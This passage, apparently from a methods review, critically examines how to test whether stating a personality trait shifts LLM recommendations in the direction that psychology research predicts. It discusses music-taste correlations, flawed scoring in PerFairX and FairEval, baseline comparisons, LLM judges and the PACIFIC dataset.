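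Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* when they tested assigned roles. They took tasks from real chats and created two versions of each, which differed only in the role. One pair differed only by the phrase "as a data scientist". Another model then played the user and continued each conversation for three to five turns. It followed the same procedure in both versions, but it saw different replies, so it could ask different follow-up questions. Ji and colleagues therefore treat only the first prompts as differing solely in the role. Later turns also reflect what was said earlier in each conversation.

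Comparing whole conversations is still useful because that is what real users experience. A small change in the first list of recommendations could grow as the user responds to it. But a difference in the fifth reply doesn't show that the model was still using the personality description. A tester can check this by giving both conversations the same earlier messages and changing only the description, but the model then has to continue from replies it might never have given.

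## Does the change go in the direction the trait predicts?

A permutation test can show that adding "I am very open to new experiences" changes a list of recommended albums, but not whether the new albums are the kind that open people like. Testing that requires a prediction about the direction of the change. The prediction is obvious for risk tolerance, but for a personality trait it has to come from research on how the trait relates to people's tastes, and most of the links found in that research are weak.

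### What traits predict about people's tastes

Several studies of personality and musical taste have had tens of thousands of participants. *Listening to the Shepard-Risset Glissando* summarizes a 2003 finding by the psychologists Rentfrow and Gosling that people high in openness tend to enjoy reflective and complex music such as classical, jazz, blues and folk. Much of the early research asked people, often students, how much they liked each genre. A weakness of this method is that two people can mean different things by "rock".

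In *Musical Preferences Predict Personality*, Nave, Minxha and colleagues instead used data from 22,252 users of a Facebook app who had completed a Big Five questionnaire, then listened to and rated 25 music excerpts, each 15 seconds long. In the largest set, participants were unlikely to have heard the excerpts before, so an artist's fame could hardly affect the ratings. The excerpts covered five broad styles. In *Universals and Variations in Musical Preferences*, Greenberg, Wride and colleagues (2022) later studied preferences for Western music among 356,649 people. The last column of the table lists the links that, according to the University of Cambridge's *Musical preferences unite personalities worldwide*, held across 53 countries.

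| Style | Examples | Main links in Nave and colleagues | Positive links across 53 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | Classical, opera, jazz | Openness, 0.16 | Openness |
| Mellow | Soft rock, R&B | Openness, −0.12 | Openness, agreeableness |
| Contemporary | Rap, electronic dance music | Openness, −0.11 | Openness, extraversion |
| Unpretentious | Country, folk | Extraversion, 0.13 | Conscientiousness, agreeableness |
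| Intense | Punk, heavy metal | – | Openness |

Both columns show that open people like sophisticated music, but they have opposite signs for openness and mellow or contemporary music. A likely reason is that open people like most music a little more than others do. Nave and colleagues removed this general liking before calculating the correlations in the table, so those correlations show which styles open people prefer relative to others. Relative preference is the better guide for recommendations because a list has a fixed number of places, and every jazz album takes a place from something else. An open user should therefore get more classical and jazz, and less soft rock and dance music.

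Studies disagree about which style of music extraverts prefer. Nave and colleagues found that extraverts liked unpretentious music, which they describe as uncomplicated, relaxing and acoustic. The international study linked extraversion to contemporary music, and Rentfrow and Gosling had found that sociable people prefer energetic, lively styles. One tester could predict country music for extraverts and another dance music, and both could cite a large study. So "I am introverted" is a natural thing to tell a chatbot but a poor choice for testing whether recommendations change in the predicted direction, and a statement about openness would be better.

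Even the clearest links between personality and musical taste are small. In the study by Nave and colleagues, no trait had a correlation above 0.21 with liking for any single excerpt. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, no correlation with a style exceeded 0.06. Schäfer and Mehlhorn (2017), in *Can personality traits predict musical style preferences?*, combined earlier studies of the Big Five and sensation seeking (a taste for intense and novel experiences) and calculated an average correlation for each of the 30 pairs of a trait and a style. Only six of these averages reached 0.1, and their overall mean was 0.058. They concluded that personality barely accounts for differences in musical taste.

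Nave and colleagues also report larger correlations for predicting one trait from many tastes. They predicted people's openness with a correlation of 0.25 from all 25 ratings, and 0.30 from the musicians that 21,929 people had liked on Facebook. The second prediction is about as accurate as a co-worker's judgement. These figures are easy to misuse, because a chatbot that reads "I am very open to new experiences" must predict many tastes from one trait. The figure of 0.16 is closer to what it has to work with.

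None of these numbers applies directly to films, books or hotels. A tester who uses films needs correlations for films. The disagreement over extraverts and dance music shows that intuition is a poor substitute.

### What a correlation of 0.2 looks like

Take a correlation of 0.2, which is stronger than most of those above. Divide people at the midpoint into high and low scorers on the trait, and do the same for the taste. A common rule of thumb adds half the correlation to 50%, so that 60% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers have the taste. If both the trait and the taste follow a normal distribution, the exact share of high scorers is

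$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

which gives 56% for a correlation of 0.2, and so 44% for the low scorers. For 0.16, the link between openness and sophisticated music, the split is 55 to 45. For the average correlation in Schäfer and Mehlhorn's analysis, it is 52 to 48. A more extreme description helps only a little. With a correlation of 0.2, about 66% of people who are two standard deviations above average on the trait like the music more than the average person does.

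A model that recommends jazz only to open users exaggerates how much their tastes differ from other users', but a consistent difference between the groups' recommendations is not itself an error. A model that always recommends one more jazz album to open users than to others also separates the groups perfectly, and this may be the best use of the limited information it has. A good test has to measure the size of the change in recommendations as well as its direction.

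### The two personality scores in *PerFairX*

*PerFairX* is one of the few studies to test whether personality descriptions make a chatbot's recommendations match the personality. Sah took five user profiles from a film dataset and five from a music dataset. For each user, ChatGPT and DeepSeek each made one list of 15 items from the neutral prompt and another from a personality prompt. Sah then scored the lists in two ways.

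The personality alignment score compares two sets of five numbers, one for each Big Five trait. The first set, $\vec{p}_u$, is the user's profile. The second, $\vec{g}_u$, gives the traits associated with the genres on the list. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{PAS}(u) = \frac{\vec{p}_u \cdot \vec{g}_u}{\|\vec{p}_u\|\,\|\vec{g}_u\|}$$

The genre score instead takes each genre $g$ on the list and adds the user's score $p_u^t$ on every trait $t$ that Sah links to that genre:

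$$\text{GPA}(u) = \sum_{g}\sum_{t} \mathbb{I}[g \in G_t]\; p_u^t$$

Here $G_t$ is the set of genres linked to trait $t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the genre is in that set and 0 otherwise. A higher value on either score is supposed to mean a better match.

| Data | Model | Personality score: neutral | Personality score: described | Genre score: neutral | Genre score: described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
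| Films | ChatGPT | 0.749 | 0.739 | 0.709 | 0.407 |
| Films | DeepSeek | 0.280 | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.336 |
| Music | ChatGPT | 0.782 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.421 |
| Music | DeepSeek | 0.315 | 0.872 | 0.731 | 0.352 |

Sah writes in the abstract that personality prompts significantly improve alignment with individual traits. The table supports this only for DeepSeek's personality score. ChatGPT's personality score fell slightly for both films and music, and the genre score fell sharply for both models. Sah describes this as a trade-off between matching a person's traits and matching their genres. But both scores use genres, and both are supposed to measure how well a list fits the same personality. If they move in opposite directions, at least one is probably not measuring fit.

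DeepSeek's large gain also depends on its puzzlingly low starting score. The gain would have been small if DeepSeek's neutral film list had matched ChatGPT's personality score of 0.749, but it scored 0.280. Both models received the same request for popular items, and their neutral lists had almost identical genre scores. Sah doesn't explain the gap in personality scores.

The cosine is a crude test of direction in any case. For example, an introvert might score 0.1 on extraversion and 0.5 on the other four traits, while a list suited to extraverts might score 0.9 on extraversion and 0.5 on the rest. The cosine between the two is 0.81, higher than any score ChatGPT received. The four traits on which the user is average dominate the result, so a list can appear to match even when it goes in the wrong direction on the user's only unusual trait.

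A more basic flaw is that the scoring is circular. None of the ten users completed a personality questionnaire. Sah inferred their traits largely from the genres they had watched or listened to, and then used links between genres and traits to score the recommendations. Someone who watched a lot of science fiction would count as high in openness, and a list full of science fiction would then count as a match for that trait. A high score may only mean that the model recommended the user's usual genres, which it could do with no concept of personality.

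The links between traits and preferences are also doubtful. Sah associates classical music with conscientiousness, but studies of listeners associate it with openness and find almost no link to conscientiousness. Documentaries count towards both openness and conscientiousness.

*PerFairX*'s example personality prompt also states a preference and drops the neutral prompt's request for popular items. The neutral film lists included *The Dark Knight* and *Inception*, and the personality lists included *Lady Bird* and *Little Women*. A request for thoughtful, emotional stories could easily produce that change by itself. Of 15 films, the neutral and personality lists shared about six for ChatGPT (Jaccard similarity 0.25) and four or five for DeepSeek (0.18). *PerFairX* therefore provides evidence that the whole change of prompt altered the lists, though it has no measure of how much they vary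 when the same prompt is rerun. It provides very little evidence that a personality trait moved them in the predicted direction.

### A score that ignores direction

Earlier in 2025, Sah, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *FairEval*, proposed a "personality-aware fairness score". They asked ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash for songs or films by a particular artist or director, first with a neutral request and then with a description of the user. They measured the similarity between each described list and the neutral one, and then how much those similarities varied:

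$$\text{PAFS} = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left|\,\text{sim}(p) - \overline{\text{sim}}\,\right|$$

$P$ is the set of descriptions, $\text{sim}(p)$ is the similarity for description $p$, and $\overline{\text{sim}}$ is the average similarity.

The score is higher when the personality descriptions change the lists by similar amounts, however large those amounts are. Suppose a model receives four descriptions, and each of the four resulting lists has a similarity of 0.2 to the neutral list. The average is 0.2, no list deviates from it, and the score is a perfect 1, even though the model has replaced most of every list. Suppose another model changes the lists less, with similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The average is 0.8, the deviations are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the score is 0.85.

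The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If a model gave the introvert's list to the extravert and vice versa, the two similarities would swap and the score would stay the same. This is reasonable because Sah and colleagues were measuring fairness, meaning whether a model treats some kinds of people less consistently than others. It is a problem only if someone reads a high score as evidence that the recommendations suit each personality.

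High scores are also easy to get. Similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the average deviation cannot exceed 0.5 and the score cannot fall below 0.5. Sah and colleagues give a top score of 0.9997 for Gemini in the abstract, but Gemini's highest score in their results tables is 0.9910. ChatGPT's top score is 0.9969 in the abstract and 0.9970 in the tables.

It is unclear whether *FairEval* tested personality. Its prompt templates have slots for race, gender and occupation. The one example that Sah and colleagues call "personality-laden" gives the user's race and sex. The results tables break the personality score down by religion, race, country and similar attributes. The paper lists modelling personality with the Big Five as future work.

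### Comparing high, low and baseline

A better test of direction has four steps:

1. Choose a trait and a taste that studies of people have linked. Before collecting any lists, write down which items will count as a match.
2. Ask for recommendations with a description of someone high in the trait, with a description of someone low in it, and with no description. Keep the rest of the request the same, and repeat each version often enough to measure rerun variation.
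3. Pool the items from all the lists, hide which version each came from, and label each one as a match or not.
4. Compare the average number of matches in the three versions.

Hiding the source in step 3 matters because many items are borderline. Someone who knows that a folk-jazz album came from the open user's list is more likely to call it sophisticated.

Suppose the request is for 15 albums, the trait is openness, and classical, opera and jazz albums count as matches. The averages come out as follows:

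| Description | Matching albums | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| High in openness | 7 | +1 |
| None | 6 | – |
| Low in openness | 1 | −5 |

Each possible pair of versions would give a different impression. Someone who compared only the high and low descriptions would see a difference of six albums and conclude that the model adapts strongly to openness. Someone who compared only the high description with the baseline would see a difference of one and might conclude that openness hardly matters. With all three, it is clear that the baseline is already close to the high end. Where 0 stands for the low list and 1 for the high list, the baseline is at

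$$\frac{6 - 1}{7 - 1} = 0.83$$

A user high in openness would gain almost nothing by stating their personality, since the model's default recommendations already suit them, while a user low in openness would get a very different list. Kantharuban and colleagues found the same pattern with race, where the default recommendations already resembled those for White users.

The example also shows how to check for exaggeration. Suppose listeners would choose an average of six such albums for themselves, with a standard deviation of three. With a correlation of 0.16, people one standard deviation above average in openness would choose about half an album more than the average, and people one standard deviation below would choose about half an album less. The expected gap is therefore one album, while the model's is six. A recommender could reasonably use a gap somewhat larger than one, since people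 who mention their openness when asking for music probably think it affects their taste, but cutting the number of albums from six to one is much harder to defend.

The three-way comparison can also reveal a model that reacts the same way to any description of personality. Suppose the high description produced nine matching albums, the low description eight and the baseline six. Without the low description, all three extra albums would seem to be an effect of high openness. But the low description also added two albums, so two of the three would come from mentioning openness at all.

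### When the word and the evidence disagree

In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) used this kind of design, but told models to act as a person with a given level of a trait instead of describing a user to them. They included a baseline with no personality and took their predictions from experiments on people. The study is indirect evidence about user descriptions, but its result is relevant to what "the right direction" means.

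One test was the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of $10 and the other can accept or block the deal. More agreeable people are more likely to accept unfair offers, and so are more open people. The other test was a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. Agreeable and conscientious people tend to give stronger shocks.

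The models matched the human pattern in only one of the four cases. Models given more agreeable roles accepted more unfair offers, as predicted. Every model tested accepted fewer when given a more open role, the opposite of the human trend. In the obedience experiment, neither high nor low conscientiousness produced results significantly different from the baseline, and agreeableness had a large effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The table shows the average shock level at which each model stopped, so a higher number means more obedience.

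| Model | Least agreeable | No personality | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 29.4 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.4 | 33.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 15.4 |

All three baselines are much closer to the least agreeable role than to the most agreeable one, so the lopsided pattern in the album example occurs in practice.

Zakazov and colleagues suggest that the models treated agreeableness as a measure of how good or evil the character was, and a good person would refuse to hurt the learner. But in the real experiment, agreeable people were apparently more inclined to go along with the experimenter. If this explanation is right, the models relied on the everyday meaning of "agreeable" rather than the evidence about people who score high on the trait.

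Recommendations could go wrong in the same way. When the everyday meaning of a trait and the evidence give the same prediction, as with openness and jazz, a correct result doesn't show whether the model has learned what such people like or is relying on a stereotype. A tester can learn more from cases where the two predictions differ. For example, classical music sounds like an orderly, disciplined taste, and Sah linked it to conscientiousness, but the listening study by Nave and colleagues found at most a negligible link between conscientiousness and any musical style. If a model recommends mostly Bach to a user who says "I am very conscientious", that would be good evidence that stereotypes drive the change.

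Zakazov and colleagues also tested whether stronger descriptions had stronger effects, using nine levels from "extremely low" to "extremely high". In the ultimatum game, behaviour rarely changed steadily from one level to the next. By contrast, the stock recommendations that Bakshi and colleagues collected rose almost in a straight line with stated willingness to take risks. The presence of a trait label may matter more than its strength, though giving a model a role in a game is very different from asking it to recommend albums.

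### Counting the correct predictions

A single prediction can come true by luck, so it is better to make many and calculate the proportion that are right. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this proportion the directional consistency rate in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*. They gave personalities to models rather than to users, by strengthening or suppressing particular artificial neurons instead of writing a prompt. They then measured accuracy on six standard tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, so only the study's method is useful here.

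Chen and colleagues tested a high and a low setting of each Big Five trait, plus a baseline. They drew predictions from psychology, such as that high openness should improve performance and high neuroticism should harm it. The high and low settings differed in the predicted direction in 14 of 19 comparisons:

$$\text{directional consistency rate} = \frac{14}{19} = 73.7\%$$

If every comparison were a coin toss, 14 or more would match the predicted direction about 3% of the time. But the comparisons share the same models and tests, so they are not independent, and this figure makes the result look stronger than it is.

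The matches may also have arisen because suppressing neurons damages a model. For most traits, the high setting was predicted to do better, and low settings of openness and extraversion impaired reasoning in all four models of similar size. If damage was the cause, low settings would do worse in most comparisons whether or not the models had anything like a human personality. A test of recommendations can avoid this problem by balancing predicted increases with predicted decreases. For example, high openness should lead to more jazz albums and fewer soft rock albums.

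All ten settings improved accuracy on the instruction-following test, by about 11 to 15 percentage points, and reduced it on one of the reasoning tests. High and low settings of the same trait changed accuracy in the same direction, so comparing them only with each other, without a baseline, would have hidden this effect.

Chen and colleagues report that 73.7% of 19 comparisons matched the predicted direction, but their breakdown by trait is inconsistent with that total. They report that openness matched on seven of eight benchmarks, but they used six. Conscientiousness has the same rate of 87.5%, which requires at least eight comparisons, and neuroticism's 57.1% requires at least seven. Those three traits alone would need at least 23 comparisons, so the 73.7% figure is best treated as an illustration.

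Even a correct match rate doesn't measure the size of the change. An increase from six jazz albums to seven counts as one match, and so does an increase from one to 15. A model that exaggerates every trait can therefore get a perfect rate, so a tester should also report the average change.

### Can another model judge the match?

Labelling thousands of recommendations by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model to judge whether a response suits the user. How closely the model's judgments match people's depends heavily on what is being judged.

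Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested five models as judges. They paired facts about real chatbot users with new requests, keeping only the facts that most of their human annotators considered relevant to the request. The models wrote a generic response and a personalized one. Three annotators and the five models then rated which response was better in light of each fact, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer generic) through 3 (no preference) to 5 (strongly prefer personalized).

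| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

People saw little benefit from personalization, and rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. Every model used as a judge gave higher ratings than people did. Llama's ratings correlated best with the human ratings but were also the most inflated on average, so a model can be relatively good at ranking responses and still greatly overstate how well they suit the user.

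Correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 are low, but the annotators agreed with one another only at about 0.33. This doesn't show that the best models judge as well as a person, because the models' ratings were compared with the average of three people's ratings, which is less erratic than one person's. If the three annotators are typical, a fourth person's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with their average, which is higher than any of the models achieved. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes the same problem in evaluations of text about software, where comparing a model with the pooled judgment of raters who disagree often makes the model appear to match or surpass people.

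The ratings are inflated partly because some models rate responses higher for appearing personalized. A response might begin "Given your interest in machine learning" and then give the same advice as the generic version. Several of the open models gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned a fact about the user in this way, while the human annotators' ratings hardly changed and Claude's went down. Models that often wrote such phrases also tended to rate them higher, but with five models that pattern is only suggestive.

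*APM* (2026) tested an instruction that told a model to act as if it knew the user well, without giving it any information about the user. A judge that also had no information about the user rated the responses 8.9 out of 10 for personalization, up from about 1.9 without the instruction. The instruction raised the rating less when the judge had a profile to check against. With one kind of profile, the rating rose by 12.5%. With another, it more than doubled, but only to 1.8.

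Other studies find much better agreement between model judges and people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students made a total of 419 judgements, each time choosing the more personalized and useful of two responses. The model judge agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that carry out tasks on a phone, the judge checked whether each explicit criterion had been met, and agreed with people 95.7% of the time.

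The *iPrefBench* result is the easiest to reconcile with the others, because checking a stated criterion is a narrower task than deciding whether a response suits someone. The students' result is harder to explain. They compared responses from small models before and after extra training, so the better response may often have been obvious. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) suggests that agreement also depends on how personal the request is. Agreement between people and models fell from about 90% on ordinary prompts to 50% on prompts rewritten to suit a particular user, and agreement between people fell from 94% to 40%. The personalized sample was very small, but people and models would plausibly disagree more when they have to guess what a stranger would prefer.

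Narrow questions are better for testing whether recommendations change in the predicted direction. When asked "Does this list suit an open person?", the judge may rely on its own stereotype of openness, possibly the same one that shaped the recommendations. The judge can answer "Is this a jazz album?" without seeing the user's description, and people can check a sample of its answers.

Narrow questions can't show whether the user would be pleased with the list, and model judges may not be able to either. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a tool that writes research reports tailored to the user's interests, and it did well with simulated users and model judges. They then interviewed 21 real users, who pointed out nine kinds of error that the judges had missed, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise. When model judges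 were used to predict whether these users were satisfied, they never did better than always guessing the most common answer. That baseline is hard to beat because the users were satisfied with 73% of what they saw, but a judge that can't beat it is no more informative than assuming that people like their recommendations.

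## Is a personality label enough, or does the model need known preferences?

Since traits predict tastes only weakly, a stated preference should be far more useful to a model than a trait label. But nobody can list all their preferences in advance, and a user who has told a chatbot about their taste in concerts may next ask about holidays. A trait might then link the user's taste in concerts to their taste in holidays.

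*Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea with PACIFIC, a dataset of 1,200 preference statements that cover 20 everyday topics and are labelled by Big Five trait. In the main result, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, chose the answer that suited the user 29.25% of the time when given randomly chosen preferences, and 76% of the time when given preferences consistent with the user's personality. How much this shows about personality depends on how the team made the questions and on what the model was given in the 76% condition.

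### How Zhao and colleagues made the questions

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated each item in the dataset: a preference based on a personality trait, a question whose generic answer would probably violate that preference, and four possible answers, only one of which fits the preference. In one item, the user enjoys live music only from the standing area near the stage and asks about tickets for a city festival. The options are a front-stage pass, a reserved grandstand seat, a cheap seat in the less crowded upper levels, and a VIP package with a quiet lounge.

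Every preference and option also has a rating from 1 to 7 on each trait. The front-stage pass scores 7 for extraversion and the other three options score 2. For neuroticism, a high rating means that an option is safe, such as a three-hour wait between flights instead of a 45-minute connection, presumably because anxious people want reassurance. Zhao and colleagues kept an item only if the correct option clearly shared the preference's trait and none of the wrong options did. This left 803 of the 1,200 preferences.

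Because of the filter, the trait always predicts the right answer in PACIFIC. An extravert, for example, always wants the most extraverted option, which is far from true of real extraverts. A model gets full marks for applying the stereotype without exception and loses some if it allows for extraverts who would prefer a seat. Human annotators mostly agreed with a sample of the labels, but this only confirms that an option such as a front-stage pass sounds extraverted, because the labels don't record real extraverts' choices. The scoring in *PerFairX* was circular in a similar way.

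During testing, the model received five preferences, but never the one an item was based on. In the random condition, the five came from a mixture of traits, and in the matched condition, they all shared the trait of the correct answer. For the festival question, a model in the matched condition might receive five statements from someone who loves busy, sociable places and have to infer that this person would want the front-stage pass. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can generalize from one subject to another.

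The weakness is that the team selected the five statements using the dataset's own labels, which identify the trait each question depends on. The abstract nevertheless refers to the user's "inferred personality". A real chatbot would have to work out both the user's traits and which of them matters for the request. When Zhao and colleagues selected preferences with a standard retrieval system, which looks for statements similar in meaning to the question, Gemma's accuracy was 30.25%, about the same as with random selection. Training the retriever to match traits raised this to 43%, which is probably a better guide than 76% to what a small model could achieve in practice.

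### What the trait labels add

The table gives accuracy for all four models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Guessing would score 25%.

| What the model saw | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.75% | 33.75% | 50.5% | 38% |
| Random preferences | 29.25% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Matched preferences | 63% | 88.75% | 97.5% | 99.25% |
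| Matched, with trait labels on preferences | 76% | 89% | 99% | 99.25% |
| Matched, with labels on preferences and options | 57.25% | 32.75% | 99% | 99.5% |
| Labels only, no preference text | 37.75% | 8.75% | 97.25% | 97.75% |
| Matched, with a reminder to consider personality | 67% | 74.75% | 99% | 99.25% |

Gemma's headline gain of about 47 points came mostly from more relevant preferences. Replacing random preferences with matched ones added 34 points, and adding trait labels added the other 13. For the other three models, the labels added at most 1.5 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini were already so close to 100% that labels could hardly have helped them, so their results are weak evidence that labels don't help. Llama had more room to improve but gained only a quarter of a point.

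With 200 questions per condition, a score in the middle of the range has a margin of error of six or seven points. The reminder raised Gemma's score by four points, which could be chance, but it lowered Llama's by 14, which is harder to attribute to chance. Adding two irrelevant preferences to the five matched ones lowered the scores of Gemma, GPT-4o mini and Gemini by only one to three points.

In two of the conditions in the table, the options have trait labels and only the correct one matches the user's label, so the model can answer by comparing labels. In the labels-only condition it has to, because the prompt leaves out the user's preferences and the text of the question and options. The prompt gives the model a personality profile and four sets of trait scores, with instructions to pick the closest match. Gemini's 97.75% shows that it can follow a matching rule, while Llama's 8.75%,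 far below chance, shows that it can't. Neither figure measures how well a model recommends.

The prompt in the 76% condition may also reveal the answer. Zhao and colleagues say this method adds labels only to the preferences, but the prompt template for it in their appendix also lists trait scores for every option. If Gemma's prompt included those scores, its 13-point gain doesn't show that knowing the user's trait helped it understand the options.

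The experiment also has no condition with a bare trait label, such as the prompt "I am very extraverted. What's the best way to get festival tickets?" with the ordinary text of the four options and no other preferences. The labels-only condition doesn't test this, because it removes the text a model would need to connect extraversion with a front-stage pass. PACIFIC therefore shows that preferences on one subject can help with another, but not how well a trait label would work by itself.

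### Can a model use preferences without recognizing the trait?

Zhao and colleagues treat personality as the hidden cause that connects a person's preferences. Gemma's results suggest that models don't identify the trait and then choose accordingly. When asked to name the trait behind a preference, Gemma recognized high openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness at least 95% of the time, but the low end of the same traits at most 5% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this failure to training that makes models reluctant to describe people in unflattering terms, and argue that the failure leads to poor recommendations for users low in these traits.

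But Gemma's accuracy on the questions themselves doesn't follow that pattern:

| Trait | Named the trait correctly | Chose the right answer from matched preferences |
|---|---|---|
| High openness | 100% | 47.5% |
| High conscientiousness | 100% | 42.5% |
| High extraversion | 95% | 50% |
| Low openness | 5% | 80% |
| Low conscientiousness | 0% | 95% |
| Low extraversion | 0% | 85% |

Gemma never named low conscientiousness correctly, yet it chose the right answer for 95% of the users who had that trait. The naming test and the questions used different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Still, the simplest explanation is that Gemma generalized directly from the users' preferences, for example from a dislike of schedules to a dislike of planned itineraries, without first inferring the user's personality.

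Preferences also matter more for users whose tastes differ from a model's usual choices. GPT-4o mini chose the answer that suited a disagreeable user 12.5% of the time when given no preferences and 95% of the time when given matched preferences.

A test on a second dataset suggests that PACIFIC's design exaggerates the value of personality. Zhao and colleagues repeated most of the experiment on PrefEval, an earlier dataset whose preferences were not written around traits. Accuracy was 82.5% with matched preferences, and adding trait labels did not change it. The standard retriever, which does not use personality information, reached almost 75%. That was 8 points behind matched preferences, compared with 33 points on PACIFIC. The comparison covers only six of the ten trait levels because PrefEval had too few examples of the other four.

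### Why a label adds less once preferences are known

Overlap between traits and preferences would produce this pattern. Suppose that openness has a correlation of $r$ with liking classical music, that liking jazz has a correlation of $k$ with liking classical music, and that openness has a correlation of $s$ with liking jazz. By itself, openness explains a share $r^2$ of the differences in how much people like classical music. If the model already knows how much the user likes jazz, openness adds only

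$$\frac{(r - ks)^2}{1 - s^2}$$

If $r$ and $s$ are 0.2 and $k$ is 0.6, openness explains 4% of the differences by itself but adds only about 0.7% once the taste for jazz is known. The preference already contains most of the information the trait could have given the model.

The result changes if the known preference is about something unrelated. If the model knows only the user's taste in hotels, which has a correlation of 0.1 with liking classical music, openness still adds about 3.4% (keeping $s$ at 0.2). A label should therefore be most useful when the user moves to a new subject. This is the strongest argument for Zhao and colleagues' idea, even though their dataset makes traits look much more informative than they are.

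They also argue that a chatbot can't search a year of conversations for every request, so it should compress them into a personality profile. As evidence, they showed Gemini 25 random preferences instead of five, and its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.5%. The drop is within the margin of error, so it shows only that the extra preferences didn't help. A summary could also describe values instead of traits. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested descriptions of people's values that a model wrote from examples of their answers. On four large datasets, these profiles kept over 70% of the information in the answers that was useful for predicting new ones. They were also more informative than demographic details in four of the five datasets that had both. This evidence is indirect because the task was to predict people's judgements, not to recommend anything to them.

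### Written profiles in recommender systems

If a recommender already has a user's history, a written profile based on that history adds no new facts. It can only make the existing facts easier to use. Kusano, Akimoto and Takeoka (2025), in *Revisiting Prompt Engineering*, tested whether it does, as part of a comparison of 23 prompts on eight datasets, including films, groceries and news. For each of 1,600 users with real item histories, the models ranked ten candidates, including the item the user chose next.

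With one prompt, the model had to describe the user in 100 to 500 words before ranking the items. Across five inexpensive models, this improved accuracy by an average of 1.3% over a plain prompt, with results ranging from a 5.9% gain for Llama 3.3 to a 5.2% loss for Amazon's Nova Lite. Other prompts, such as one that had the model rephrase the task first, did somewhat better. Stronger models gained little from these prompts. In a smaller test with 160 users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.621 with the plain prompt and 0.628 with the best alternative, on a scale where 1 means the chosen item always came first.

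Kusano and colleagues also told the model to pretend to be the person with that history. Accuracy fell by 4.8% on average, and by 10.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. This prompt also moved the history into the system message, but another prompt that did so without asking the model to play the user lowered accuracy by only 1%. Few studies compare describing a user to the model with having the model play that user on the same recommendation task, though this one used lists of items rather than personality descriptions.

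*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google has tested with live traffic on a video platform with billions of users. A small version of Gemini reads the titles of videos that a user has watched, sorted into groups, then writes a short label for each group and suggests related new topics. Google calls the result a persona, but it contains interests rather than personality traits. For one user, an unsorted list of titles produced the label "bengali tv shows", while the sorted list produced the names of individual series. In offline tests, profiles based on sorted titles also came closer to the topics that users had clicked on. Google thus improved its profiles by making them more specific, whereas a trait label is less specific than even the vaguest of these interests.

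For over 30 days, Google compared its existing recommender with a version that also used the profiles. Watch time rose by 0.04%, active users by 0.03%, and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. The increases in watch time and active users were statistically significant, and on a platform this large they add up to a lot of viewing. But they are tiny for each user, as one would expect if the recommender had already learned most of what the profiles contained. The test also can't separate the value of describing users from the value of showing them new topics, because the profiles did both.

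When shown, videos from the new topics were 13.6% more likely to be watched than videos from the summaries of existing interests. However, the ranking system showed them about 41% less often and may have let through only the most promising ones, so the higher rate doesn't prove that the new topics suited the users better.

In a survey of US users, over 80% said that a label described a group of their videos very or extremely closely, and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the topic. Dissatisfied users mostly complained of missing, outdated or repeated interests, or of interests based on a few stray videos. Users can easily spot most of these errors about what they like, but they would find an error in a hidden personality score much harder to notice.

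### What a label is worth for a new user

Most of the gain in what Google calls satisfied watch time came from casual users. Wang and colleagues suggest that written profiles are better at making sense of a short history. But the system creates profiles only for people who have watched enough videos, so the result doesn't extend to new users. A personality label should be most useful for them, because they have no history to supply the preferences that made a label redundant.

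Kusano, Abe and Takeoka (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?*, measured how well a model can recommend items to a new user from a few facts about them. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of 50 films, three of which the user later watched, and asked it to pick ten. When the model was given only the user's age, gender and occupation, it picked an average of 0.8 of the three films. With one film from the user's history instead, it picked an average of 1.2. Picking at random would average 0.6.

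Even the small gain from 0.6 to 0.8 may have little to do with the personal details. The other 47 films were a random selection, and films that people have watched tend to be popular, so a model could beat random picks by choosing famous titles for everyone. Kusano and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 some information about the user in every condition, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from popularity.

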